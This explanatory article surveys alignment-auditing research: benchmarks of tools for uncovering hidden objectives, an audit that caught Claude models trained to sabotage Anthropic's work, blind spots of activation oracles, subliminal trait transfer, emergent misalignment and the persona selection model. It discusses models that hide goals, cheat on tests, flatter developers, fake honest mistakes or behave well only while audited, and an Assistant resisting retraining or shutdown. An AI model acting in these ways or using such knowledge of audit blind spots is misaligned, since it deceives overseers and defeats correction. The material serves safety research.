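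White-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed results. On models trained with documents and the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger secrecy training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger secrecy training with example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

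SAEs did help in one case. On a model with the weaker secrecy training, the agent found the skepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. It saw features related to AI governance and then questioned the model about policy. But with either of two assisted black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 runs. Assisted user sampling also exposed models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated other people. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 on another, while no white-box tool helped.

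Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons:

- **Too little use:** the agent never tried unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **Distraction:** models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.
- **The wrong hypothesis:** for a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles.

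These problems may shrink as agents improve, so the ranking partly reflects how well Claude Haiku 4.5 could use each tool. None of the 13 configurations included a search of the training data, the method that had decided the 2025 game. AuditBench therefore doesn't test whether SAEs help an auditor who has the data, as in the omelette example.

### Three overt saboteurs

AuditBench compares auditing tools, while *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Treutlein led the work, and Marks is the last-listed author. The concern was that a Claude model used inside Anthropic might sabotage the development of its successors. Such sabotage is also a danger for the plan to have models align the next generation.

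The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its conversations with the five models. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the other two.

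The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarized thousands of them. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. All five models, including the harmless ones, also behaved worse in general than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

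The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model that makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or one that recognizes an audit and behaves well until it is over. The result supports only the narrow claim that an audit with a person involved would probably detect a current Claude model openly working against the company.

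### Activation oracles and their blind spot

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Researchers usually start with a copy of the model they want to study. They insert the recorded activations into the copy's processing and train it to answer questions about them, such as whether a text is positive or what words came next. An auditor can then ask the oracle questions such as "What is the secret word?"

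Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that its method matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. Adam Karvonen is the first of the paper's eleven authors and Marks is the last. They warned that an oracle might work out an answer that the original model had never reached, or make up something plausible. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* supports this concern with evidence that oracles often succeed by paraphrasing text near the activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

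In the original tests, researchers trained the oracle on a clean model and then used it on a version with a planted flaw. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested the case where no clean model exists. They trained one oracle on a small model with a planted preference for Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the quirk of the model it was trained on but could still detect the other model's quirk.

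MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model* gives approximate detection rates from the study's charts. When the oracles read the difference between two models' activations, the oracle trained on the model with an Italian-food preference detected that preference at a rate of about 0.19, compared with 0.65 for an oracle trained on a clean model. For submarines, the rates were about 0.03 and 0.69. In a second experiment, with models that hid a word, an oracle trained on a clean model recovered 38.8 percent of the words from requests for hints, while oracles trained on the model hiding the word recovered 21.6 percent.

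Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation. For a prompt x, the activation is roughly

a(x) ≈ μ + d(x)

where μ is the model's average activation and d(x) is what the particular prompt adds. The oracle's training questions are about the prompt, so their answers depend on d(x), and the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present. If the model it learned from always had a preference for Italian food, that becomes part of the background. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not tested the mechanism directly. They also studied the worst case, in which the oracle's starting model fully expressed the quirk. An oracle trained on an earlier version of a model might do better, if the behavior had not yet developed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also found that oracles trained on a model hiding a word fail to recover it.

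Introspection adapters have a similar weakness. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model that makes the model describe what it has learned. It is trained on many models with known behaviors. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), led by Keshav Shenoy with Marks as a co-author, reports 59 percent success on AuditBench. It gives 53 percent for the best earlier tool, but the current AuditBench paper lists one at 58 percent, which leaves the adapters a lead of about one point.

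On the rebuilt model from the 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them. It also often reports behaviors that a model doesn't have. The model described a behavior in 22 to 26 percent of answers when the researchers added it after training the adapter, compared with 8 to 10 percent when the behavior had been there from the start.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

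The results on oracles and adapters bear on the main objection to this line of work, which is that nearly all the evidence that audits succeed comes from flaws researchers planted, usually through brief fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Such training can leave clear traces in a model's activations. Flaws that develop gradually, during pre-training or throughout post-training, may not leave such traces, and there may be no earlier version without the flaw for comparison.

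Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three quirks in 54 small models using seven training methods. The method strongly affected how well interpretability tools worked, and the researchers concluded that current models with planted flaws are doubtful stand-ins for models with real flaws. In AuditBench, average success across tools also varied, from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest. If results depend this much on how a flaw was planted, success on planted flaws is weak evidence that the tools would find flaws that arise unintentionally.

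Planting an objective can also make an audit harder. Marks noted that the model from the 2025 game was less coherent than a real product and odd in ways unrelated to its objective, and the saboteur test had a similar problem. So the bias doesn't always favor the auditor, though the evidence on oracles and adapters suggests it does when a tool depends on a clean starting model.

Marks raised the objection himself in August 2025, writing that it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws, since researchers might develop techniques that work only on them. He defended planting flaws because it lets researchers measure what an audit misses. With a real model, they can check whether each reported problem exists, but they have no complete list of its problems. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit,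 and they respond by testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

Marks also suggested testing auditors on released models whose faults are now known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. These faults would not be artificially planted, but the test would favor faults that users could easily notice. Anthropic's agents have already found behaviors in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that the agents can find natural behaviors, but not how many they miss.

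Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote that current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so simply provoking them in conversation works very well. He did not expect this to work on the systems that concern him most. Marks's persona selection model, by contrast, predicts that audits will stay tractable. Greenblatt accepted that very powerful systems might also be poor at keeping secrets, but they would then be much easier to audit, so he thought it more useful to prepare for systems that hide their aims well.

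## Subliminal learning and the persona selection model

Marks has also studied how models acquire traits, and one result makes auditing harder. The successful teams in the 2025 game found the planted documents by searching the training data, but a model can also pick up a trait from data in which no reader can find any sign of it.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Marks, reported that the student may also acquire traits of the teacher that are unrelated to those outputs. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

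In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on them. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favorite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers.

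Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references. Cloud responds in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait.

Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models, and a theorem in the paper suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and a small training step moves the teacher by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. If J describes how the outputs on those prompts change with the parameters, and η is the step size, then in the simplest case (squared error) the student moves by

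Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument no longer holds if the two start with different parameters. It also covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer in real training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation so far of which traits transfer. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a single steering vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, almost nothing transferred. For four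 animals, adding the vector did not change the model's stated favorite, and preferences for those animals did not transfer.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small LoRA add-on. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer with full training in a 160-million-parameter model. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, though it was usually weak. Among the runs that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed.

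Complex traits may be harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) proposes a general account of how training gives an assistant its traits. To predict text well, an LLM has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say, so it learns to simulate many personas in pre-training. According to the persona selection model (PSM), post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, the LLM is like an author and the Assistant is like a character, and the goals and beliefs belong to the character.

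Marks and his co-authors don't claim the idea is original. They credit earlier writing by Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, by Hubinger et al. and Murray Shanahan et al. in 2023, and by others since. Their contribution was to name the idea, collect the evidence and work out what it implies for developers.

The forum copy of *the persona selection model* puts the claim in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the LLM a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example counts as evidence. To predict the effect of training on an answer y to an input x, a developer should ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. The conversation also supplies evidence, so the same model can present somewhat different Assistants in different contexts.

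### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained an LLM to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow fault produces broad misbehavior. In another case, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming that the United States had 38 states.

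An example with invented numbers shows how the PSM explains this. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the LLM gives a 2 percent probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code unasked 50 percent of the time, and any other character 1 percent of the time, by mistake. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of malice is

(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

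A second independent example would raise it to about 98 percent. A malicious character also does harm outside programming, so the misbehavior spreads.

If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both kinds of character would comply equally often, the code is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 2 percent. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad answers in the training data but change the prompts to request them. Models trained on the same insecure code with such prompts did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the same remedy for a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research. The company compares it to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

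The calculation treats fine-tuning as only updating the LLM's beliefs about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this strict view is somewhat too strong for the evidence. It is also easy to choose probabilities that fit a result once the result is known. Inoculation prompting is better support than emergent misalignment alone, because the training answers are essentially the same in both cases and only what they imply about the character changes.

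### Persona features and the Assistant axis

If post-training selects an existing character, researchers should find traces of that character in the model before post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with versions that had become emergently misaligned. They found a "toxic persona" SAE feature that became more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening the feature increased the misbehavior, and suppressing it reduced it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

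Lu and colleagues found a direction in model activations called the Assistant axis. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the Assistant, the model seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. The axis already exists in pre-trained models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also move a model away from the Assistant.

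*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detected emotional content equally well in pre-trained models and models trained to follow instructions. The researchers count this as direct support for the PSM. But a model with new goals of its own could also reuse its old concepts of emotion, so the result supports the reuse of concepts more than the claim that a persona is in control. Marks and colleagues also warn that features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers overestimate the evidence for the PSM.

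### The coin flip

One of their own experiments is harder to explain. They wrote a message in which a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, which the model likes, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice, as in some of the audits described earlier.

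The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, the pre-trained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a neutral predictor of coin flips should. The Assistant's preferences affected the outcome of the flip even though the Assistant was not speaking.

Post-training also creates some new features, which made up less than 1 percent of the total in one study. They often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch.

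### Where the goals are

These findings matter because the PSM leaves open whether anything apart from the Assistant pursues goals. If nothing does, developers can make a model safe by giving the Assistant safe intentions. Marks and colleagues compare three main views on this question.

| View | What pursues goals | How it could explain the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The LLM itself, an alien agent that plays the Assistant as a mask | The LLM has adopted preferences like the Assistant's |
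| Router | Mostly the personas, but a simple mechanism chooses between them and can serve a goal of its own | Marks and colleagues give no specific explanation |
| Operating system | Only the personas, which the LLM runs as a neutral simulator | The Assistant's traits leak into other text |

The shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a popular image for LLMs. The strong version of the image takes the LLM to have goals of its own, which fits poorly with what models do outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, with no sign of pursuing a goal.

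The router view creates a problem for audits. Marks and colleagues imagine an LLM that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case Bob is telling the truth, so an auditor who searches the activations for signs of lying might find none, even though the system as a whole is withholding the information. Optimism about audits under the PSM rests partly on the idea that dangerous behavior will come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and this example is an exception.

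More reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, could make the PSM less accurate. Networks that start from random parameters have used it to learn superhuman chess and Go without human games to copy, so goal-directed behavior doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why LLMs may still rely on personas. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character is an easy way to learn to behave like a helpful person. The first reason is weaker when there is more post-training, and the second is weaker when the task is unlike anything a person does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

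They say they have no intuitive sense that the PSM became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. The critical post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily select for human concepts such as "helpful", but still describes persona theory as an incomplete model of present and future AI and a risky basis for making superintelligence safe. The objection is strongest for the systems Marks fears most, because they would probably need the most training beyond imitating people.

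### Role models and moral status

In one example of a borrowed character, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. They advise developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in pre-training improved the finished assistant's behavior, and more descriptions of bad behavior worsened it.

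Role models matter most for traits that few fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. The PSM also affects small training choices. An assistant that must keep its instructions confidential should say that it can't reveal them, because training it to say it doesn't know them would suggest that the Assistant is a liar.

The most disputed advice in "The Persona Selection Model" is to treat the Assistant in general as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. People usually think they deserve moral consideration, so an Assistant modeled on people may think the same about itself. If the Assistant also believes humans have mistreated it, the LLM may portray it as resentful, and even as sabotaging its developer. Training the Assistant to deny moral status could backfire if the LLM models it as lying under pressure.

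Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, December 2026).

The PSM gives some support to this objection. A character who believes it has interests worth protecting may resist being retrained or shut down. Marks and colleagues predict that an Assistant that dislikes harmful requests won't want to be retrained to comply with them. They propose making the Assistant genuinely comfortable with how people use it, partly through better role models and partly by not using it in ways that no plausible character would accept. They cite no experiment comparing models taught that their welfare matters with models taught that it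 doesn't. Measuring how often each kind of model resists shutdown would test both positions.

### Can the PSM explain subliminal learning?

Subliminal learning and the persona selection model (PSM) seem incompatible at first. Almost any character might continue a list of numbers with 412, 533 and 654, so the list should be almost no evidence about who wrote it. The PSM's test question therefore implies that training on the list should leave the Assistant unchanged.

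The formal version of the PSM could still accommodate the result, though this is an inference that Marks and colleagues do not make. The teacher is the same LLM playing a character who loves owls, and its numbers differ slightly from those it would write otherwise. Suppose each list is, on average, 0.1 percent more likely to come from the owl lover. Over 10,000 lists, the odds in favor of that character would grow by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Another model would associate different numbers with owls, which would explain why transfer between models is weak. This account also fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that the student learns nearly the same vector that the instruction produced in the teacher.

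Another finding from Nief and colleagues is consistent with this. A student fine-tuned with an instruction beginning "You are Qwen" used "wolf" in 50.4 percent of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 12.9 percent with no instruction. The model may have learned something about a character called Qwen. However, when there was no name, the preference became attached to the conversation's formatting marks instead.

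Other results are harder to explain as inference about character. Gisler, He and Qiu found in *You Didn’t Have to Say It like That* (2026) that a teacher's paraphrases pass on its love of an animal even when the text expresses dislike of that animal. A reader would infer the opposite preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Long and Paulo used no teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers but excluded from the training signal the numbers they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed the model's stated favorite, although no character had written the numbers. The most effective numbers differed even between models built with the same recipe.

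*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights strengthened the effect, which suggests it depends partly on accidental structure in the network. The researchers ran only one version of this test and do not consider the cause settled.

Even if the formal PSM can account for subliminal learning, its practical advice can't prevent it. A developer who follows that advice and asks what sort of person would write a teacher model's number sequences has no reason to reject them. The danger is greatest when teacher and student share a base model, which could easily happen under the plan Marks described if models write training data for successors built on the same base.
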